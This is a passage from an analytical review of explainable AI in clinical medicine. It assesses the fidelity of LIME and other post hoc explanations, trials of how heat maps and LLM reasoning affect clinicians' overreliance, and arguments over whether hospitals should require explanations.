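These comparisons show that a false model can give understanding, but not that a particular LIME explanation does. The comparison is weakest for factors that LIME gives a weight of zero. According to Fleisher, a scientific model can mark a factor as unimportant by giving it a value so obviously false that any competent user recognises the simplification. Physicists know that molecules attract each other, but a doctor who sees a zero next to the drug has no such background knowledge and will probably take it literally. With a very wide neighbourhood, LIME gives the drug in the four-patient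 model a zero even though the drug changes every patient's prediction by 20 points.

Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare now, because different methods often disagree and developers can manipulate them. Fleisher claims only that nothing in principle prevents them from giving understanding. The argument is convincing, but a hospital still has to find out whether the method it wants to buy does so.

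### Predicting what the model will do

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on more practical grounds, arguing that they can improve "functional understanding" even if they do not reproduce the model's reasoning. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Doctors who can do this have some causal understanding of the model, so they can better decide how much weight to give its output. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy.

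The fall-prevention surrogate shows why the ability to predict the effects of changes matters. A doctor who relied on it would be right about 95% of the hospital's existing patients but always wrong about the effect of changing one feature. Moving a patient to the other medicine group never changes the flag, and moving them to the other age group always does, but the surrogate predicts the opposite.

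Hatherley and colleagues give a similar example about people. A manager rejects a plan for new equipment and cites a lack of money, but is worried about how the plan would affect their own job. The lack of money may be a good justification, but anyone who took it for the real reason would wrongly expect the manager to approve the plan once the money arrived.

They also point out that experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgments, yet people rely on them. They ask why explanations of AI should meet a higher standard. One answer is that a higher standard is easier to enforce for a model. A hospital can change one input and run the model again, but it can't make a doctor judge the same patient again with no memory of the first time.

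Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez to support the idea that a false representation can be useful. But Páez thinks functional understanding falls well short of what explainable AI is supposed to achieve, and that people need simplified models to grasp how the system works inside. Which of them is right depends on the task. A doctor who wants to know how a new lactate result might change a score probably needs only functional understanding. A developer checking whether the system relies on a shortcut needs more, because the shortcut may not show up in any of the changes the developer thinks to try.

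### Tools with a limited range

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also compare simplified explanations with scientific models, but they see the comparison as a reason for caution. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering, but not for satellite navigation, which has to account for general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's equations safely because they know when the equations are too inaccurate for the task.

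People who receive a simplified model of an AI system need the same kind of knowledge. Mittelstadt and colleagues say they must know where the simplified model is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. The narrow LIME fit for the four-patient model is exact for three kinds of patient and breaks down for those who are neither frail nor on the drug. None of its behaviour is uncertain, because we can check all four kinds. With 46 yes-or-no features, there would be about 70 trillion kinds of patient, too many to check more than a tiny fraction.

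A simplified model can be easy to read, accurate or valid over a wide range, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with someone who decides that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If it had three wings, they would assume it was a bee that had lost one. If it had two, they might think it was a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" could describe this reasoning, because the effect of losing a wing depends on how many are left and on the number of legs.

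Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that simplified models can be very useful to experts who know the models' limits, but that their value to other people is highly questionable. In 2019, they found that researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations held. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer counterfactual explanations, a method they had proposed, because software can calculate a counterfactual exactly, but they acknowledge that a single alternative case may be irrelevant to what the user wants to know.

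Fleisher disagrees with critics who deny that simplified models can give understanding, but also says that the ideal gas law is useful partly because people understand the conditions under which it works. So both sides could accept that a simplification is safe to use if people know its limits. Users of present methods often do not know those limits, and the two sides disagree mainly about how serious an objection this is.

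### Testing what an explanation leaves out

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) proposes a way to separate useful simplifications from deceptive ones. The paper contrasts the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, that model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so the problem with the nitrogen model cannot just be that it contained one.

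Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's criterion that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check that the ideal gas law meets this criterion at low pressure by adding the forces between molecules back in, which barely changes the result.

For a black box b and an explanation model e, Sullivan considers three possible rules based on the criterion:

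- Map: e(x) = b(x), for every input x.
- Elimination: b(x without Y) = b(x), for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- Probability: for every input x, the probability that another rule, such as map or elimination, holds is above a chosen threshold t.

Sullivan thinks the probability rule could suit developers looking for bugs or bias, but may not suit users who want the actual reason for a decision.

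Someone who reads the drug's flat partial dependence plot as an account of what affects individual scores would treat the drug as irrelevant. The elimination rule tests this by removing the drug from the input. Sullivan does not specify what should replace a removed feature, but the plot, read this way, fails the test under either obvious choice. Switching the drug input changes every patient's prediction by 20 points, and replacing it with the average over both values changes every prediction by 10 points.

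An alert is a yes-or-no decision, so it can pass the test even when the score fails. With a threshold of 50%, patients who are not frail never trigger an alert, so a doctor who cares only about alerts for these patients can safely ignore the drug. For frail patients, whether there is an alert depends only on the drug.

The same flat line can be a good simplification for someone with a different question. Suppose a manager wants to know how the hospital's average score would differ if all patients were on the drug or none were. The average would be 40% in both cases because the drug's opposite effects cancel, so leaving them out doesn't change the answer. But the manager should not assume that the number of alerts would also stay the same, because half the patients would trigger an alert if everyone were on the drug and none would if nobody were.

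This is why Sullivan wants researchers to state an explanation's purpose before they judge it. A counterfactual about lactate can explain a score well even if it ignores how lactate depends on other features, provided the model ignores this too. If the purpose is to advise the patient, the explanation has to include those real-world connections.

The map test is not enough by itself. If, as before, every older patient takes five or more medicines and no younger patient does, the fall-prevention surrogate passes the map test on all 1,000 patients. But it fails the elimination test for every one of them, because it treats age as irrelevant when changing the age group would always change the flag. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may need to pass both tests.

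The elimination rule can accept an explanation that includes irrelevant features. An explanation that named both age and medicines would pass because it leaves out nothing that matters, but it would still credit medicines with an influence they do not have. To catch this, an analyst also has to change each feature the explanation mentions and check whether the output changes. Strevens's preference for the smallest possible set of features would also favor leaving medicines out, but the elimination rule does not enforce that preference.

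Sullivan knew of no experimental test for elimination. The sufficient reasons defined by Bassan and colleagues come close to a formal test, because the features outside a sufficient reason can take any value without changing the output. Sufficient reasons are hard to compute for neural networks, but an analyst can try a sample of values for the supposedly irrelevant features. If any of those values changes the output, the explanation fails.

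Sullivan applies these standards and finds a considerable risk that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations fail them. This judgment is qualitative and assumes that the methods are meant to meet Strevens's criterion. Some of the evidence comes from deliberate attacks, which show that LIME and SHAP can hide the most important feature, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

One remedy is to use several explanations together, as chemists do with incompatible models of chemical bonds. For example, reading the flat plot alongside the drug's permutation importance of 0.02 shows what the plot alone hides. Sullivan warns that using several explanations can also confuse people, and that there is no settled rule for combining them when they conflict.

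A simplification that passes the tests can still mislead people who do not know it is a simplification. The flat plot would be much less likely to mislead with a caption such as "average over all patients; individual scores change by −20 to +20 points". The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues provide this kind of information.

### Whether useful explanations are achievable

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. One of their nine themes is whether useful explanations are achievable. Some authors argue that reducing a model with millions of parameters to a form people can understand must lose too much. Others argue that no single explanation can suit developers, doctors and patients. For the opposing view, the review quotes Holm's comparison with the ideal gas law and the reply that people can explain their decisions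 without tracing the signals through their neurons.

Blackman and Veerapen side with the defenders. They argue that all medical science simplifies complex natural phenomena, so if simplification alone invalidated an explanation, doctors could not explain anything to patients either. They see no problem with the audience, because an explanation can be written for the doctor, who then simplifies it for the patient, as with a laboratory result. They add that even if explanations are possible, it does not follow that medicine must require them. They conclude by dismissing the arguments against achievability as "practically irrelevant".

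They are right that losing information is not a fault in itself. But calling the arguments irrelevant goes too far, because a hospital needs to know whether the explanations on its screens work, not just whether explanations can work in general. LIME failed in practice on the eye-disease data that Qureshi and colleagues tested, where its surrogate gave a different answer from the model for almost half the patients.

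The comparison with medical science also needs care, because simplified medical explanations have sometimes been badly wrong. Blackman and Veerapen's own review quotes the example of radical mastectomy, which doctors long preferred to less drastic surgery because they thought that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this simple, plausible theory was false.

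Laboratory results are a better model for explanations of AI than Blackman and Veerapen suggest. A lactate result normally comes with units and a reference range, so the doctor knows what to compare it with, whereas an AI explanation may show a bar labelled "drug: +0.05" without even identifying the comparison group.

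## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A useful explanation should lead a clinician to follow a model's advice more often when it is right and overrule it more often when it is wrong. In experiments, explanations have sometimes done only one of these, and sometimes neither.

### Following right advice and overruling wrong advice

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a lung lesion, a simple formula gives the share of cases a clinician gets right:

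clinician's accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × O

Here p is the share of cases in which the model is right, A is how often the clinician follows right advice, and O is how often the clinician overrules wrong advice. Someone who always accepts the advice has an A of 100% and an O of zero, and is exactly as accurate as the model. To beat the model, a clinician has to catch some of its errors without rejecting too much good advice. (With more than two possible diagnoses, overruling wrong advice may only lead to a different mistake.)

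Researchers call following wrong advice overreliance, and it can be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to wrong advice, not how often they receive it.

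A clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* allows for this by also checking how often unassisted physicians made the same errors as an AI assistant they could not see. The assisted physicians showed a possible sign of overreliance, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

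*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes studies that ask people which explanations they prefer, and others that test whether people can predict the model's outputs. It cites evidence that people's preferences do not correspond to how well they can predict those outputs. For a tool meant to support diagnosis, the most direct test is whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the same advice alone.

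### Why more trust is not always better

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines calibrated trust as trust that matches how trustworthy a system is. Doctors who ignore medication warnings because too many are irrelevant may trust the system too little. The operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty software, trusted it too much, and patients suffered severe harm. An explanation that increases trust helps when people trust a system too little but does damage when they already trust it too much.

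*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* describes a web-based study of pathologists in which 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. This increase would be good if the system deserved more trust than the pathologists had been giving it, but a survey of trust cannot show whether it did.

Trust can also change without any clear change in accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a simulated conversational AI. The AI explained each suggestion with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Highlighted text received the highest trust ratings, although the researchers had expected the lowest. The format had no significant effect on accuracy.

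That experiment was poorly suited to finding an effect on accuracy. The doctors chose from three options and were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, which left little room for improvement. Every doctor also saw an explanation in every case, so the results cannot show whether having an explanation is better than having none.

### Heat maps for an accurate model and a biased one

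*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

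Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six patients using a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see each prediction with a heat map, an instance-level explanation, and 231 to see the prediction alone.

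| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. This interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. The heat maps clearly did not remove it, since clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had without AI. But the interval also includes a benefit of seven points, which would be more than half of the loss.

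The heat maps did contain clues to the bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density. To detect the fault, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was responding to its density, connect low density with old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A clinician with a sick patient and a plausible diagnosis may not work through all of these steps.

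### Heat maps that made radiologists more accurate

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. All the radiologists saw a model's score for each image, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map.

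The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images that a radiologist classifies correctly. It was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The heat maps did not slow the radiologists down.

All of the gain came from healthy images, since both groups found 90.4% of the diseased ones. Based on the averages, radiologists without heat maps wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy images, and those with heat maps did so in about 10. In a hospital, heat maps could save some patients an unnecessary scan, but radiologists would not find any more disease.

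| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (A) | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice (O) | 57.7% | 50.8% |

So the heat maps made radiologists more willing to follow the model both when it was right and when it was wrong. Its published detection rates imply that the model was right about 45 of the 50 images, which makes p 0.9. Ordinary accuracy, which counts every image equally, was therefore

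- without heat maps: 0.9 × 72.4% + 0.1 × 57.7% = 70.9%
- with heat maps: 0.9 × 82.1% + 0.1 × 50.8% = 79.0%

The extra good advice that radiologists followed far outweighed the extra errors they accepted. With the same values of A and O, heat maps would reduce accuracy only if the model were right less than about 42% of the time. Hospitals are unlikely to buy a model that inaccurate, but a model that is accurate overall can still fall below that level for a particular group of patients. The fall in O is also uncertain, because it is based on only five images per radiologist and has no reported significance test.

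Senoner and colleagues attribute their results to heat maps helping people both to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. This was true in their experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers, who looked for defects in circuit boards, but not in their experiment with radiologists. Factory workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. Hatherley and colleagues quote the claim to explain why clinicians did better, so this part of their defence of post hoc explanations relies on the results from the factory workers.

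In a smaller experiment, adding heat maps to a model's predictions made no clear difference to accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

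### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations, again instance-level, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a model much weaker than the best now available.

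| Advice from GPT-4 | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

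(The ranges in the last column arise because the researchers separated cases in which the explanation was right from those in which it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, beating those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Those who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than the group that saw five diagnoses, but about as often as the group with little or no explanation.

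The groups also received advice of different quality, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers. It answered 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it. One case in 20 is five percentage points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and explanation were right, but it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that the second analysis excludes the cases where the advice may have made the most difference. The trial is good evidence that this form of advice helped radiologists, but it does not establish how much of the benefit came from reading the reasons.

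### When a correct explanation misleads

Kayser and colleagues separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the advice. They showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with suggestions from a model that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. These ratings don't measure how faithful the explanations were to the model.

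Written explanations led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the three forms of explanation. The effect also depended on whether the explanation and the advice were right:

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Helps clinicians notice the error | Misleads clinicians into agreeing |
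| Right advice | Confuses clinicians and lowers accuracy | Convinces clinicians |

An explanation can be correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, because the same finding may have several causes. For example, a model might accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the image will find that it matches, and may accept the diagnosis for that reason. More accurate explanations could therefore increase overreliance unless the model's diagnoses also improve.

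### What the February 2026 review counted

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Explanations were a factor in 19 of them. Some measured performance, such as diagnostic accuracy, and some measured attitudes, mainly trust:

| Outcome | Studies | Increase | No effect | Decrease |
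|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Attitudes towards the AI | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

These totals show that explanations do not reliably improve performance, but explanations could still have an effect on average, because counting studies ignores the size of each effect and the uncertainty around it. Suppose two trials each find a gain of three points, with a confidence interval from −0.9 to 6.9. A reviewer would count two studies with no effect, but combining their data would give an interval from 0.2 to 5.8, which is evidence of an improvement.

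The categories also leave out important details of each study. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is one of the six counted as "no effect", although its results do not rule out a useful benefit. Senoner and colleagues' experiment counts as an improvement, but the review also lists it among three studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Another of the five improvements comes from a study that compared two kinds of explanation but had no group that received no explanation, so it cannot show that explanations helped.

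The attitude totals are even harder to interpret, since less trust is sometimes better. In two of the three studies that found a decrease, trust fell when the system explained incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues consider this drop desirable and recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust, not simply more of it. They also want researchers to measure attitudes, decisions and performance together, which only five of the 45 studies did.

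Most of the evidence comes from artificial settings. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical practice. Twelve used simulated AI, and three used language models. The search ended on May 1, 2025, so it missed the trials by Spitzer et al. and Chu et al.

### Why the results differ

Heat maps are probably most useful when the difficulty is finding something. A factory worker can look at a highlighted spot on a circuit board and tell whether a component is missing. If nothing is wrong there, the worker can tell that the model made an error. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had a harder task, because they had to combine symptoms, laboratory results and an X-ray to work out why a patient could not breathe. Knowing which parts of the X-ray influenced the model was not enough to determine the cause.

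Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that the more obvious an explanation made the AI's mistake, the less people relied on wrong advice. The participants were members of the public recruited online, not clinicians, and they worked on a difficult task with different kinds of explanation. The result fits the contrast between circuit boards and bone density, although the task was not medical.

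An explanation may also help clinicians catch one kind of error but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. Explanations of individual lesions helped the radiologists check whether the software had identified each lesion correctly, but did not help them judge the logic it used to assign a stage.

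Expertise matters too, but not consistently. Nine of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that AI advice helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts tend to accept less advice, which protects them from errors but also makes them miss some good suggestions. One study found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. Experts may be better at judging whether a weak suggestion has a sound reason behind it.

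The benefit of an explanation may also depend partly on which other explanations the clinician has seen. Senoner and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment, apparently the one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which explanations added only 1.5 points to accuracy. They suggest that participants trusted the good explanations less because they had also seen biased ones.

### Information about the whole system

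In the experiments described above, clinicians mostly saw explanations for one case at a time. Very few studies compare these explanations with information about the whole system, such as its training data, known failures or error rates.

Jackson and colleagues found two studies that compared local with global explanations. Local explanations led to better performance in one and more agreement with the AI in the other, though more agreement helps only if the advice is right. In the performance study, the local explanation was a box around the suspicious area of an X-ray, and the "global" one was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside the patient's own. The local explanations were better when the advice was right, with no clear difference when it was wrong. A typical X-ray of pneumonia does not show a physician when the model tends to be wrong, so the study did not test the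 system-level information a hospital would most want.

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, also compared local and global explanations in simulated diagnoses, but focused on satisfaction and trust. Another study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that telling clinicians how well an AI performed increased their trust in it, but this does not show that they became better at recognising its mistakes.

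In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing both levels together. Twenty Dutch radiologists took a tutorial on what the AI could do and where it commonly failed, with examples of missed nodules and false alarms. Half had to answer questions during it. All twenty then assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules. The AI gave its predictions either alone or with an explanation listing each nodule's size, solidity, margin and location.

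Both versions of the tutorial improved the radiologists' understanding of the system. Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanations significantly affected how often they changed their assessments, and trust fell significantly among those who saw explanations. With only five radiologists in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every participant received a tutorial, so the experiment also could not test whether information about failures improves decisions. The model did not produce descriptions of the nodules, so two radiologists had written them by hand. The descriptions that participants judged therefore played no part in the predictions they were supposed to explain.

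A direct comparison between explaining the whole system and explaining one decision would be easy to design. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, some clinicians could have received a warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, instead of a heat map highlighting the patient's bones. The warning might well have worked better, but someone would have had to know about the fault to write the warning.

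### Proposed remedies for overreliance

Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians reach their own judgment before they see the AI's advice, or making them wait 30 seconds for it, so that they think about the case instead of simply accepting an answer. This is sensible, but the evidence on clinicians does not clearly support it. In the one study of timing in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians performed better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar research, in which early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones made little difference.

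A more recent trial by Everett and colleagues tested language-model advice as a first and as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

Having clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing a model's advice could reduce overreliance and still make decisions worse overall, because someone who has already settled on a diagnosis may resist good advice as well as bad. If a model is right in 90% of cases, a one-point change in how often clinicians accept its correct advice affects accuracy nine times as much as a one-point change in how often they override its wrong advice. A rule that raised the override rate for wrong advice by ten percentage points but lowered the acceptance rate for correct advice by two would reduce accuracy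 by 0.8 points. It could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more dangerous than the ones it caused.

Hatherley and colleagues also suggest showing several recommendations or explanations. Kayser and colleagues found that a heat map and a written explanation of the same suggestion worked better together than separately. But when Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses, the radiologists followed the first one in most cases where it was wrong. A list of five may look complete, which could discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

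Another option is to show how confident the model is. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the model's displayed confidence was high. The wording of advice may matter too, since clinicians in another study agreed more often with instructions than with neutral descriptions. Describing the findings without recommending an action might therefore reduce overreliance, but clinicians might also ignore more good advice.

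In Jackson and colleagues' review, general education about AI did not affect trust, and greater knowledge of AI either made no difference to decisions or was associated with worse ones. They recommend testing more specific training, in which clinicians receive feedback on how well they use the AI's advice. None of the 45 studies in the review had tried this. A radiologist could learn, for example, that she rejects too many correct warnings about small lesions and accepts too many false ones about large lesions.

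## Which level of explanation medicine should require

Trials have not shown that explanations reliably improve clinicians' decisions, so hospitals cannot assume that requiring an explanation with every output will benefit patients. Writers on medical AI disagree about what hospitals should require instead, partly because they have different levels of explanation in mind.

### A literature without a consensus

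Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and found their 34 publications, which came from 25 journals over six years. A running total of papers for and against requiring explainability showed no consensus and no trend over time. A count of papers measures opinion and is weak evidence of which side has the better argument, so Blackman and Veerapen also assessed the arguments.

They trace the two camps to two philosophers. Alex John London put accuracy ahead of explanation. Luciano Floridi wanted to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

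Blackman and Veerapen conclude that a black box should not make clinical decisions by itself, because patients must be able to understand and appeal a decision. But they see no need for a tool to explain its outputs if a clinician oversees it and can explain the decision. They complain that many supporters of explainability treat the two situations as the same.

The distinction is useful, but it depends on what clinicians do as well as on the software. If a doctor accepts every output, the tool is autonomous in practice. Blackman and Veerapen also liken black boxes to clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone and doctors can depart from them. The comparison is weak because anyone can read a guideline and see which patients it applies to, even if the evidence behind it is limited.

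They still want developers to be open about training data and testing, so that a doctor can check whether the data included patients like the one being treated. This is information about the whole system. They consider it unnecessary to give a reason for each output.

### Explanations for audits

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also want thorough validation. They think explanation methods are useful for auditing a model, but oppose using them to justify its output for an individual patient. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for one case, so they fall back on intuition. An auditor can compare many cases, change the inputs and rerun the model.

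*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which researchers trained three neural networks to detect stages of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate. The researchers used LIME, an explanation method, to map the brain regions that influenced each network's output. The maps had some regions in common, but each also highlighted different ones. A doctor who saw only one map would not know that the others existed or which regions were medically important.

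Explanations can also create false confidence. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, cites an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. Ghassemi wanted doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population in its training data.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images, where a highlighted patch does not show which feature of the patch affected the prediction. A glucose value in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation highlights glucose and body mass index, the doctor can judge whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. Doctors can also report suspicious explanations, which may reveal faults in the whole system.

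Named features remove one source of confusion, but others remain. A doctor who reads "drug: +0.05" in the four-patient model still doesn't know what the number compares. The point about reporting is stronger, because doctors see cases that an audit may have missed. In the hospital that sent lactate values in the wrong units, a doctor who saw a lactate of 18 in an explanation could have reported it. But the doctor would then be part of the audit, which is close to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

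### Reliability before explanation

London would judge medical AI the way medicine judges drugs, preferably by randomised trials. In passages that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London argues that doctors often do not know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, and that careful testing is frequently more reliable than theory. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades, for example, without being sure how it stabilises mood. London adds that any preference for a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

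Grote objects that trial results carry over to new settings less well for models than for drugs. When a drug trial has included the relevant kinds of patients, doctors often expect a similar effect elsewhere. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because that hospital labels its data differently, treats different patients or uses different cameras.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier flags every X-ray taken on a portable machine. In one hospital, staff use portable machines for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so the classifier is right 90% of the time, and a trial there might find that it helped patients. In a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, it would flag every patient. Drugs can also work differently in different places, but they act on the body, which varies less between hospitals than equipment and routines do.

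According to *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022), Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate after training on well-lit, centred images. In practice, many photographs were dim, blurred or off-centre, and the system became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. Grote cites poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that openness about development can expose them without explaining outputs. The Google case supports their view, because no explanation would have improved the lighting, and a short trial in the clinic would have revealed the problem. The portable-machine example supports Grote, because a system-level explanation could expose the shortcut before the second hospital bought the classifier, while further trials at the first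 hospital would not.

Cinà and colleagues argue that medicine need not choose between testing and explaining. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials, but trials are slow and expensive, and many new treatments fail them. An explanation could help developers discard a clinically implausible model before a trial, or help researchers decide which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups. Neither use requires a doctor to interpret an explanation at the bedside.

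### Readable models and better explanations

Grote thinks opacity matters when it keeps developers from understanding the whole model well enough to judge whether it will generalise, or keeps clinicians from knowing whether a particular output rests on medically sensible grounds. A model that is interpretable by design could help both.

Grote does not expect decision trees or regression formulas to replace neural networks for difficult images. He favours hybrids that build parts people can understand into a network. Barnett and colleagues built one for mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples to compare new lesions with. Training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the picture. For each new lesion, it can show the region it used and the earlier examples that region resembles.

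In Grote's account, the radiologists had an area under the curve of 0.91 and the model's was about 0.07 lower. Given one malignant and one benign lesion, the radiologists would rank them wrongly about 9% of the time and the model about 16%, though Grote calls the two results close. Grote acknowledges that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done, so nobody can say how much accuracy was lost by making the model readable.

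Blackman and Veerapen argue that some cost is always possible, because explainable models are a subset of all models:

best performance of any explainable model ≤ best performance of any model

This is true but has limited practical importance. The two sides can be equal, and developers cannot choose from all possible models. They have to find a good one with limited data, and a wider search can end with a worse model. In the pneumonia project, the readable model ranked patients slightly better than the random forest did. The inequality is also no reason to avoid post hoc explanations, which leave the original model unchanged.

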